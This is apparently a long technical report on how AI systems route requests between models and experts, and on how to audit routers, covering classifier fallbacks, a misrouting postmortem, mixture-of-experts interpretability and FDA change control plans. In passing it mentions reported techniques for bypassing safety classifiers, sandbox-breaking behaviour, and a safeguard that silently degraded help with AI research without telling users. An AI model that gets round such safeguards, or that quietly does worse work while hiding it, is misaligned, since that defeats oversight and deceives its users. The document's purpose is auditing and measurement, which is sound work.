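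Opus, the fallback, is safer mainly because it is less capable, so a harmful answer from it would help an attacker less. Falling back to Opus also gives innocent users something better than a refusal, as Anthropic argued at the launch.

The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This is the same trade-off as setting a low alarm threshold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch on the second day.

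Anthropic reported at launch that switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate was far higher in some kinds of work. In June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported technique for bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

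A switch to another model can look like a decline in the original one. When BridgeBench's developers retested Fable 5 after it returned in July, its debugging score on their benchmark had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Rentier Digital explains that 9 of the 12 debugging tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, and the benchmark had scored each of them as zero. The new score therefore mostly measured how often the classifier sent tasks to Opus, not how well Fable could debug. It also didn't measure what a user would have received, since Opus might have solved some of those nine tasks.

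#### What the user sees

Anthropic's own apps show a notice when the model has switched and label the response with the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, after which the original text may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch, and an auditor who has only the user's messages may be unable to explain the switch.

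Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code and a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could treat the block as a finished answer, much as the agents in *Experience Rot* trusted a calendar service that had accepted a useless call. According to WaveSpeedAI, the reply also has a field naming the classifier that fired, so developers can log which one blocked each request.

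#### Later versions

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the safeguards by rewriting the rules that define which biology questions are allowed, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. Switches to another model on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable now usually answers everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5.

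Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next release. The founder of a routing company told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

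These are all relative reductions. The only overall rate, 5% of sessions in June, predates the July classifier, which increased switching, so readers can't tell from the published figures how often Fable switches now. Fewer switches are an improvement only if the classifiers still catch dangerous requests. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, but to check this, an outsider would need to know how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests.

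### When the router causes the change

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers in August 2025. The answers to those requests got worse, although neither what users asked for nor the model's weights had changed.

The error began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during the incident had at least one message misrouted.

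Customers who reached Claude through other companies were less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The fault persisted for some users because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Suppose that 1,000 users send 50 messages each and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted. If each message is routed independently, about 330 users have at least one message misrouted, and most of those have only one. If every user stays with one server, eight users have all 50 messages misrouted and the rest have none. Anthropic's routing fell somewhere between these extremes. Some users reported a serious decline while others saw normal performance, which made the reports hard to interpret.

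#### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. The company gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a degraded model could still pass. The test results were noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other faults appeared in late August and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. One of these faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

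A small share of bad answers is also hard to detect in an average. If misrouted answers score one standard deviation below normal and make up 0.8% of all answers, average quality falls by only 0.008 standard deviations. Detecting that drop with CUSUM would take about 216,000 scored answers, by the approximate formula with a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 answers. If 16% of answers were misrouted, it would take about 540. If the monitor tracked each group of servers separately, about 14 answers from the wrong group would be enough. Recording which servers produced each answer would therefore help far more than scoring more answers.

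Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and had it on all platforms by 18 September. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of the system, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. The continuous tests matter more for routing errors, because a test that connects directly to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty router.

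Later events suggest that sensitivity remained a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies after weeks of internal tests found no decline in quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop, and that the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

### Measuring what an update to the router changed

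Developers can test a new router before release by running it and the old one on the same requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions of the system produce for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request on or authorising an action. D is the probability that these outcomes differ. Developers estimate it on a fixed set of test requests. For a router, an auditor can treat the selected model as the outcome.

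In an invented example, a company tests two versions of a router on 1,000 requests.

| | New version selects the strong model | New version selects the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Old version selected the strong model | 860 | 40 |
| Old version selected the weaker model | 40 | 60 |

Both versions send 100 requests to the weaker model, so a chart of the switching rate would show no change. But they send 80 of the 1,000 requests to different models, so D = 80/1,000 = 8%. The new version may have stopped blocking 40 harmless questions and started blocking 40 dangerous ones, or the reverse. D is the same in both cases, but someone can inspect the 80 requests to see which happened. Abbas and colleagues stress that a nonzero D is not itself a failure.

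D cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. In Anthropic's incident, Sonnet 4 answered the request whether or not it reached the right server, so D would have been zero if the outcome was defined as the model that answered. D would have detected the misrouting if the outcome was defined as the group of servers that handled the request, provided that the test requests passed through the production router. Abbas and colleagues recommend pairing D with a test of whether the answers are correct.

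Chance also affects D. If a router sometimes makes different choices for the same request, two runs of the same version will disagree, so an auditor should measure that disagreement first. A random test set can also miss rare changes. If an update affects one request in 1,000, a set of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none that are affected. D also counts every disagreement equally, whether the request was to polish a meeting note or to move a customer's money, so Abbas and colleagues also want developers to report failures by severity.

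### What an audit of a router needs

To audit a single answer, an investigator first needs to know which model wrote it, including the exact version and thinking level. This information should come from the software that served the answer. A model's own statement about its identity is weaker evidence because it may be wrong.

The investigator also needs to know why the system chose that model. The remedy differs depending on whether the question seemed hard, a biology classifier fired or the user reached a limit, even if the same model answers in all three cases. Anthropic's notice and the classifier field provide part of this information. The record should include the router's version, because a router that keeps learning may no longer make the same choice. The labels that OpenAI and Anthropic show to users name the model but not the version of the router or classifier that selected it.

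An auditor still cannot tell from these records whether the choice of model was right. That requires matched tests, which means running the same request, with the same conversation history, on each model. The table gives invented results for 400 requests.

| Requests | Fast model correct | Reasoning model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that the router sent to the fast model | 170 | 180 |
| 200 that the router sent to the reasoning model | 90 | 150 |

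The reasoning model is better on both groups, but it would look worse in the company's ordinary logs, which would contain only the answers that users received. In those logs, the fast model would be 85% correct and the reasoning model 75%, because the router gives the reasoning model harder questions. In the matched tests, sending the second group to the reasoning model gained 60 correct answers, while keeping the first group on the fast model lost 10. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the time and money saved and on how serious the ten errors are.

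Outsiders can run only some of these tests. OpenAI explained that when GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used the whole routed system, while developers who called "gpt-5" through the API got only the reasoning model, so a test through the API did not reproduce the product. With Fable, anyone can send a blocked request to Opus, but most people cannot make Fable answer it. Approved organisations can get closer to seeing Fable's answer by using Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

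### Automatic routing and disclosure

Companies route requests automatically mainly because strong models are expensive and slow, and most requests don't need them. Suppose a strong model costs 10 cents per request, a small one costs 1 cent, and 900 of 1,000 requests are easy. Sending everything to the strong model costs $100. If a router sends the small model all the easy requests and, by mistake, ten hard ones, the total is $18.10, a saving of $81.90. But if the small model gets those ten wrong and the strong one would have got them right, routing loses money once each error costs more than $8.19.

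Abbas and colleagues therefore argue that a router should consider the consequences of an error as well as its probability. They also warn against counting only the operator's costs. The company keeps the $81.90, but its users may suffer most of the harm from the errors, so the company has an incentive to route too many requests to the cheap model.

Routing also means people don't have to understand a menu of models, and the rise in free users' use of reasoning shows that many won't choose a slower model unprompted. It also let Anthropic release Fable 5 earlier. The company estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

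A router can provide all of these benefits without hiding the switch from users. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a router for programmers that takes into account how complex the task is and which models are available. Users can hover over any response to see which model wrote it, and can override the router's choice.

Anthropic initially hid from users when one of Fable 5's safeguards was active. The launch documents disclosed that the system would reduce the quality of its help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". He distinguished this from the visible biology and cybersecurity switches, which he considered frustrating but within Anthropic's rights (Interconnects'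 *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). Other critics worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and so affect fewer innocent users.

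The argument about probing has some merit, since an attacker can learn from each notice that an attempt has failed. But Anthropic already used visible switches for hacking and biological weapons, where the potential harm is greater. Outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal way around Fable 5's classifiers in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. A hidden safeguard also does more damage each time it is triggered by mistake. Without a notice, a researcher who could have rephrased the question or used another model may instead publish a benchmark result or build on code that the system had deliberately made worse.

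A company could also disclose which model answered without revealing exactly what triggered the switch. This would tell an attacker less than a detailed explanation would, and users could still find out that a worse answer came from a different model.

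## Routers inside mixture-of-experts language models

An assistant's router picks one model for a whole request. Many of those models contain their own routers, which pick a few experts for each token at each layer. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that in early 2026, every openly available model in the top fifty of LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, was a mixture of experts. A log of the selections would show which parts of the network produced each token, but not why the router selected them or whether the agent's situation had changed.

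### How a router selects experts

At each layer, a list of numbers x represents the current token. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights W to give each of the layer's N experts a score:

s = Wx.

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and discards the rest. If T is the set of selected experts, the weight of each expert i in T is

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with the sum taken over the experts in T.

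The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts compute, Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The router selects the first two and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not run. If the third expert's score rises from 0.5 to 1.1, it replaces the second. In a robot policy that blends all its experts, the same small change would shift the weights slightly.

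Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026). That makes 384 selections for every token. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects 8 of 256 experts per layer (*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, 2026). Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

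### Why training balances the load

Without a correction, training tends to concentrate the work on a few experts. Only the selected experts process a token, so only they learn from it, which gives the router more reason to select them again. The others stay undertrained and waste memory. Developers therefore usually add a penalty to the training objective. A common version is

penalty = λ × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

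where fᵢ is the share of a batch's selections that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert before discarding all but the top k, and λ is a small constant.

If four experts receive equal shares of the tokens and equal average probabilities, each fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ is 1. If the router splits all tokens evenly between the first two experts, with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.6. Training then lowers the scores of the first two experts relative to the others.

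The penalty depends only on these totals. Yoon and colleagues point out that it does not measure whether a different set of experts would have predicted a particular token better. A router can therefore spread its load evenly while sending tokens to experts that predict them worse than others would.

### Experts with several unrelated roles

The developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture of experts, concluded in 2024 that its routing followed syntax more closely than topic, as *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) recounts. They counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as scientific papers, legal documents and computer code. They were surprised to find no obvious patterns by topic. If each expert had handled one subject, such as medicine or programming, the experts would have resembled MBCD's policies,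 each of which handled one context.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means that the source is neither overrepresented nor underrepresented among that expert's tokens. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that OLMoE, an open research model, has clearer routing patterns by subject and vocabulary than Mixtral, and recommends studying routing for specific inputs and layers instead of giving each expert a universal label.

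Lasy and colleagues conclude that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated topics, which they call superposed specialisation. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts, far fewer than the narrow topics in ordinary text, so each expert has to cover many. One expert in layer 12 responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic parts such as diodes.

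The researchers suggest that unrelated topics share an expert because they rarely occur in the same passage and so interfere with each other less. Load balancing may also separate related topics, because its penalty forces the router to spread each subject over many experts when a training batch covers only a few subjects. This explanation seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens can cover many subjects.

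### How RouterInterp describes an expert

RouterInterp is a method for writing a description of when a router selects an expert. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the names of electronic parts. For gpt-oss-20b, the list has 131,072 features, with about 64 or 128 active for each token. The method has three steps:

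1. It finds the features that help the expert get selected. An expert's margin is its score minus the score it has to beat to enter the top k. The method estimates how much the margin would fall without each feature, and favours features whose support is stronger when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't. It keeps up to 45 features per expert and assigns no feature to more than one expert.
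2. For each feature, it collects passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, along with passages in which the feature is active but the router selects others.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the passages and writes a single description.

Lasy and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 100 new passages for each expert. The highlighted tokens had gone to the expert in 15 of the passages, and the model had to identify those 15 from the description alone. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that were among the 15) and recall (the share of the 15 that it flagged) and has a maximum of 1.

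| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp's description | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Flagging every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In one configuration on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, a description would correctly flag about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. The descriptions are clearly better than lists of tokens, but an auditor could not rely on a description to predict whether the router would select the expert for a given passage.

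The method probably loses some of the information when putting it into words. A simple classifier that predicted selections directly from the features scored 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, although the scores are not strictly comparable because the classifier made a prediction for every token. Its score fell to 0.19 when the researchers kept only one active feature per token, so the selection depends on many features at once. The classifier scored only 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduced the model's state least accurately.

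To test whether an expert's features belong to one subject, Lasy and colleagues sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. Features from a single subject should fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts are far from handling one subject but are less mixed than chance. One cluster is a strict standard, since an expert that specializes in medicine might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and treatments.

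Lasy and colleagues cite an experiment in which disabling a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. This shows that those experts matter a great deal to refusals, but they may do many other things as well, so an auditor who saw them active could not conclude that the model had received a dangerous request.

### A state that only the routers read

RouterInterp relates a selection to features of the text. A selection also depends on what earlier layers computed, and ordinary models keep no separate record of how that influence builds up. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, designed a model that does. Each token carries a state of 128 numbers, which the routers read but the experts do not. The state starts at zero, and at each layer the model does the following:

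1. The router scores the experts using both the ordinary representation x and the state s, so the scores are Wₓx + Wₛs.
2. The selected experts and a shared expert process x as usual.
3. A small network reads the shared expert's result and proposes a change of between −1 and 1 to each number in the state.
4. The model adds the proposal to the state and limits each number to the range from −5 to 5. The change that remains after this limit is the write. If a number stands at 4.8 and the proposal is 0.5, the write is 0.2.

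Because the state starts at zero, it always equals the sum of the writes so far. This makes it possible to divide the state's influence on a later selection exactly among the earlier layers. Let wₐ and w_b be the router's weights on the state for two experts, a and b. The state's contribution to the margin of a over b is

(wₐ − w_b) · s = Σ (wₐ − w_b) · Δs,

where Δs is the write from one earlier layer and the sum runs over all of them. Javat and Kazakov call the list of these terms the routing ledger.

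In an invented example, three earlier writes contribute +1.2, −0.3 and +0.4 to expert a's lead over expert b, so the state puts a ahead by 1.3. If the ordinary representation puts b ahead by 1.0, a still scores higher overall by 0.3. If it puts b ahead by 1.5, b scores higher by 0.2, even though the ledger is the same. The ledger therefore fully accounts for the state's contribution to the decision, but the decision also depends on the ordinary representation.

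The state also lasts for only one token. It records the computation as that token passes through the layers, then resets for the next token, so it holds no record of an event such as a tool changing ten minutes earlier.

### How much the routers use the state

Javat and Kazakov converted two small language models, SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) and Gemma (270 million), into mixtures with 16 experts per layer, two of them active for each token, plus a shared expert. The converted models had about 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about 31 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version three times, along with an ordinary mixture without the state and a version in which each write replaced the state instead of adding to it.

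Removing the state's contribution from a router's scores, while leaving everything else fixed, changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2 family and 69.9% in the Gemma family. Weakening the contribution by a quarter changed the pair in about 12% and 17% of decisions, respectively.

The routers clearly use the state, but this does not show that the state improves their choices. They learned to rely on it during training, as RMA's walking policy relied on its code. A decision also counts as changed if only one of the two experts differs. Removing the state still changed about 72% and 58% of decisions in the version that kept only the latest write.

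Writes before the most recent one made up more than 90% of the total size of the ledger's entries in both model families. The accumulated state also predicted the top-ranked expert four or eight layers later more accurately than the latest write alone did, by 19.4 percentage points in SmolLM2 and 12.2 in Gemma.

The state added less than 1% to the number of arithmetic operations, but on one graphics processor, processing a single text took 20% longer in SmolLM2 and 13% less time in Gemma. The researchers attribute these differences to implementation details.

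Before comparing quality, they set two limits: perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 1%, and the average score on four standard tests could fall by at most one percentage point. SmolLM2 met both limits. Gemma met the perplexity limit, but its test result was inconclusive. Its average score fell by 0.16 points, but with three training runs the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.66 points to a gain of 1.35.

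### What happens when a write is removed

The ledger is a form of attribution, which divides a result among its sources. Its values can differ from the effects measured by intervention, because removing an early write can change which experts run next, and so change both the ordinary representation and the later writes. In the invented example, removing the write that contributed +1.2 might lower the margin by much more or much less than 1.2.

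Javat and Kazakov tested this on 96 routing decisions in each family. For every decision, they removed each earlier write in turn, recomputed everything that followed, and measured the change in the margin. The table shows how well three methods predicted the ranking of the writes by effect, using one trained model from each family. The correlation compares the predicted ranking with the true one, and the percentage is how often a method's top choice was the write with the largest effect.

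| Ranking method | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the write | 0.19, 14% | 0.34, 52% |
| Ledger | 0.37, 25% | 0.82, 80% |
| Write multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to it | 0.77, 77% | 0.89, 84% |

The last method works better because it estimates how a write's effects travel through later layers. In SmolLM2, the largest ledger entry corresponded to the most influential write in only a quarter of the decisions, so an auditor who treated the ledger as a ranking of causes would have picked the wrong write in the rest.

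Removing the ledger's top write also changed some later selections but had little effect on the model's next-token probabilities. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after the removal was 0.0016 in SmolLM2 and 0.016 in Gemma.

### Attribution without a new architecture

Much of this information is available from ordinary models. Javat and Kazakov used an existing method to split a trained router's input into the contributions of earlier components. In their ordinary mixtures, the method's rankings correlated at 0.57 and 0.62 with the effects of removing those components, while a method based on sensitivity reached 0.72 and 0.78. These figures cannot be used to judge which method is better than the other, because they cover different components from the ledger's, but they show that useful attribution does not require redesigning the model.

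The routing state is also not the only source of information about later selections. The researchers trained a classifier on 128 numbers derived from the same model's ordinary representation. It predicted later selections with 83% accuracy in SmolLM2 and 84% in Gemma, compared with 81% and 77% for a classifier trained on the routing state.

The ledger's main advantage is that an auditor who has the writes, which the model produces as it runs, can later ask about any two experts without running the model again. Storing the writes for 2,048 tokens takes 15 megabytes in SmolLM2, or nearly 8 gigabytes per million tokens. That is a lot for a small model, but an operator could store them for only a sample of requests.

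Javat and Kazakov tested the design only on models about 200 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an operator would need to train an existing model further to add it. The state's 128 numbers also have no assigned meaning, so a ledger might show that a write in layer 4 favoured a certain expert, but not that it did so because the text was about medicine. A description from RouterInterp could suggest such a reason, within the limits of its current accuracy.

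### Whether the selection was right, and whether it mattered

Neither a description nor a ledger shows whether other experts would have done better. Yoon and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 30.5 billion parameters, using the models' own correct solutions to difficult problems, mainly in mathematics. At one token and one layer, they replaced the router's selection with each of 32 alternative sets of experts of the same size, then measured the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

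In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made almost no difference for 79% of tokens, because all 33 sets of experts tested made the correct token very likely. For the hardest 7%, the router's selection gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, and the best alternative gave it 60.6%. The router's selection was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance.

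The 20-point gap exaggerates the router's mistakes, because the researchers picked the best of 32 alternatives after seeing the answer, and the best of 32 will usually beat a single choice. The router's selection ranked among the top ten for 37% of the hardest tokens, compared with 30% by chance, so it was roughly average among the sets tested.

In a follow-up experiment, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, and slightly raised two models' success on competition mathematics. This is better evidence that the router could improve. Some errors on hard tokens therefore come from the choice of experts rather than from a lack of ability in the experts.

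Other interventions test whether the choice of experts affects what a model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the scores of chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B while it generated text. Favouring the experts used most often for a particular format changed the text. Favouring experts linked to a concept, such as religion or money, made related words more likely but hardly changed the text. They found evidence that a format, once started, reinforces itself, which may explain the difference. A visible shift in expert use can therefore have little effect on behaviour.

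### Routing as a sign of a changed situation

A router selects experts separately for each token, so its selections vary constantly even when the agent's situation stays the same. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that token-level routing breaks up coherent sequences of actions, and that selections remain spread over many experts even within one coherent segment of text. In the early layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models, the token alone determines the experts, so the selections carry no information about the situation beyond what is in the tokens.

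Small disturbances to a model's input can also change which experts the router selects. Li and Wicker added random noise to the numbers that represent the input and measured the overlap between the experts selected with and without the noise, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.94 with the weakest noise and 0.53 with noise ten times as strong.

Totals of expert use over many tokens are more informative. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) summarises how much OLMoE uses each expert over a whole prompt. Prompts for the same kind of task had similar patterns of expert use, and a simple classifier could identify the task type from these patterns with high accuracy.

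This is compatible with experts that have many unrelated roles. Suppose an expert receives 12.5% of the tokens in ordinary prose and 15% in code. A single token is almost no evidence of which kind of text the model is processing, but over 1,000 tokens the expected count rises from 125 to 150. If the selections were independent, that would be a rise of 2.4 standard deviations. OLMoE has more than a thousand experts, and a classifier can combine their counts.

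An auditor who can read the text can already tell prose from code without expert counts, so routing would be more useful if it could reveal that an input is unlike the model's training data. Li and Wicker tested this with Granite, a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on one set of science questions, then measured how well signals from its routers distinguished those questions from others. The table shows the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Entropy measures how evenly a router spreads its probability over the experts. The learned variance comes from a modified router that estimates how uncertain each expert's score is, which adds about 1% more computation.

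| Unfamiliar questions | Entropy of the ordinary router | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Science, easier set | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Science, harder set | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Medicine | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Law | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Entropy is a weak signal, probably in part because a router's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0, so if an unfamiliar input lowered every expert's score equally, the entropy would not change. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which uses closely related methods, also found entropy weak, and found that uncertainty worked better when measured before the scores were converted to probabilities. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) studied small add-on experts and found that harder or more ambiguous inputs made the router's probabilities more even. Its full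 method raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs only from 0.640 to 0.668.

These signals are too weak to identify a single question as unfamiliar. If they followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of familiar questions would catch about 14% of unfamiliar ones using entropy and 24% using the learned variance. The signals could be more useful for detecting a lasting change. Under the same assumption, CUSUM limited to one false alarm per 1,000 questions would need about 45 unfamiliar questions in a row to detect the change using entropy and 15 using the learned variance.

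A weak signal can also trigger a more careful check of an answer. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, a detector reads the routing patterns of a model that processes both images and text, and its output selects a prompt for reviewing the answer.

Li and Wicker used only multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than an agent's work with tools. Routing signals also depend only on what the model reads, a limit that better routers would not remove. After a silent change like the reversed priority scale in *Experience Rot*, the routers would receive the same input as before and, apart from numerical noise, select the same experts.

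## Medical software retrained under a plan approved in advance

When a context change lasts, developers may have to retrain the model on data from the new context. Medicine has the most developed rules for checking retrained models, because regulators review many devices before companies can sell them. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,247 devices that use AI, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most of this software only makes predictions. It flags a scan or sounds an alarm, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do.

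### A sepsis alert in the first weeks of the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many. Many American hospitals use the model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis and triggers an alert when the score is high. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 patient arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

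| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But if the missing patients had never triggered alerts, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%, so something about the patients who remained or had just arrived was triggering more alerts.

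Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The new patients may have been so ill that the alerts were justified, in which case the change was an input shift. Or Covid-19 may have given patients without sepsis the readings that used to indicate it, which would be concept drift. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals respond to sepsis alerts with procedures that assume a bacterial infection. The counts show that the alerts had become a burden, but they are not enough to determine whether pausing them was right.

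Relying on nurses to notice was normal practice. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) says that clinicians are generally responsible for identifying and reporting such problems, and asks whether they are prepared to do so. A simple control chart might have been faster. With limits at three standard deviations, based on the eight weeks before the first case, a chart of the share of patients with an alert would have crossed its limits in the week beginning on day 7. A chart of the number of alerts would not have done so until the week beginning on day 21, because patient numbers were falling. These results are based on averages over 24 hospitals, so Michigan's chart could have looked different.

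Slower changes are harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the training period. A nurse who saw that increase spread over most of a decade might well think it was normal.

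### What a change control plan contains

A US company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again before releasing the new version. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve certain changes before the company makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

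1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether people or software will carry it out. It also states whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or copies will adapt to their own hospital or patient.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the score that a new version has to reach before anyone has trained that version.
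3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA now lists a version from August 2025 as final. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did. The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized.

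If the company follows the plan, the FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of each update again. The company tests its own model and keeps the records, so the audit depends on how good the protocol was when the FDA approved it and on whether those records are honest and complete.

### One example, inside and outside the plan

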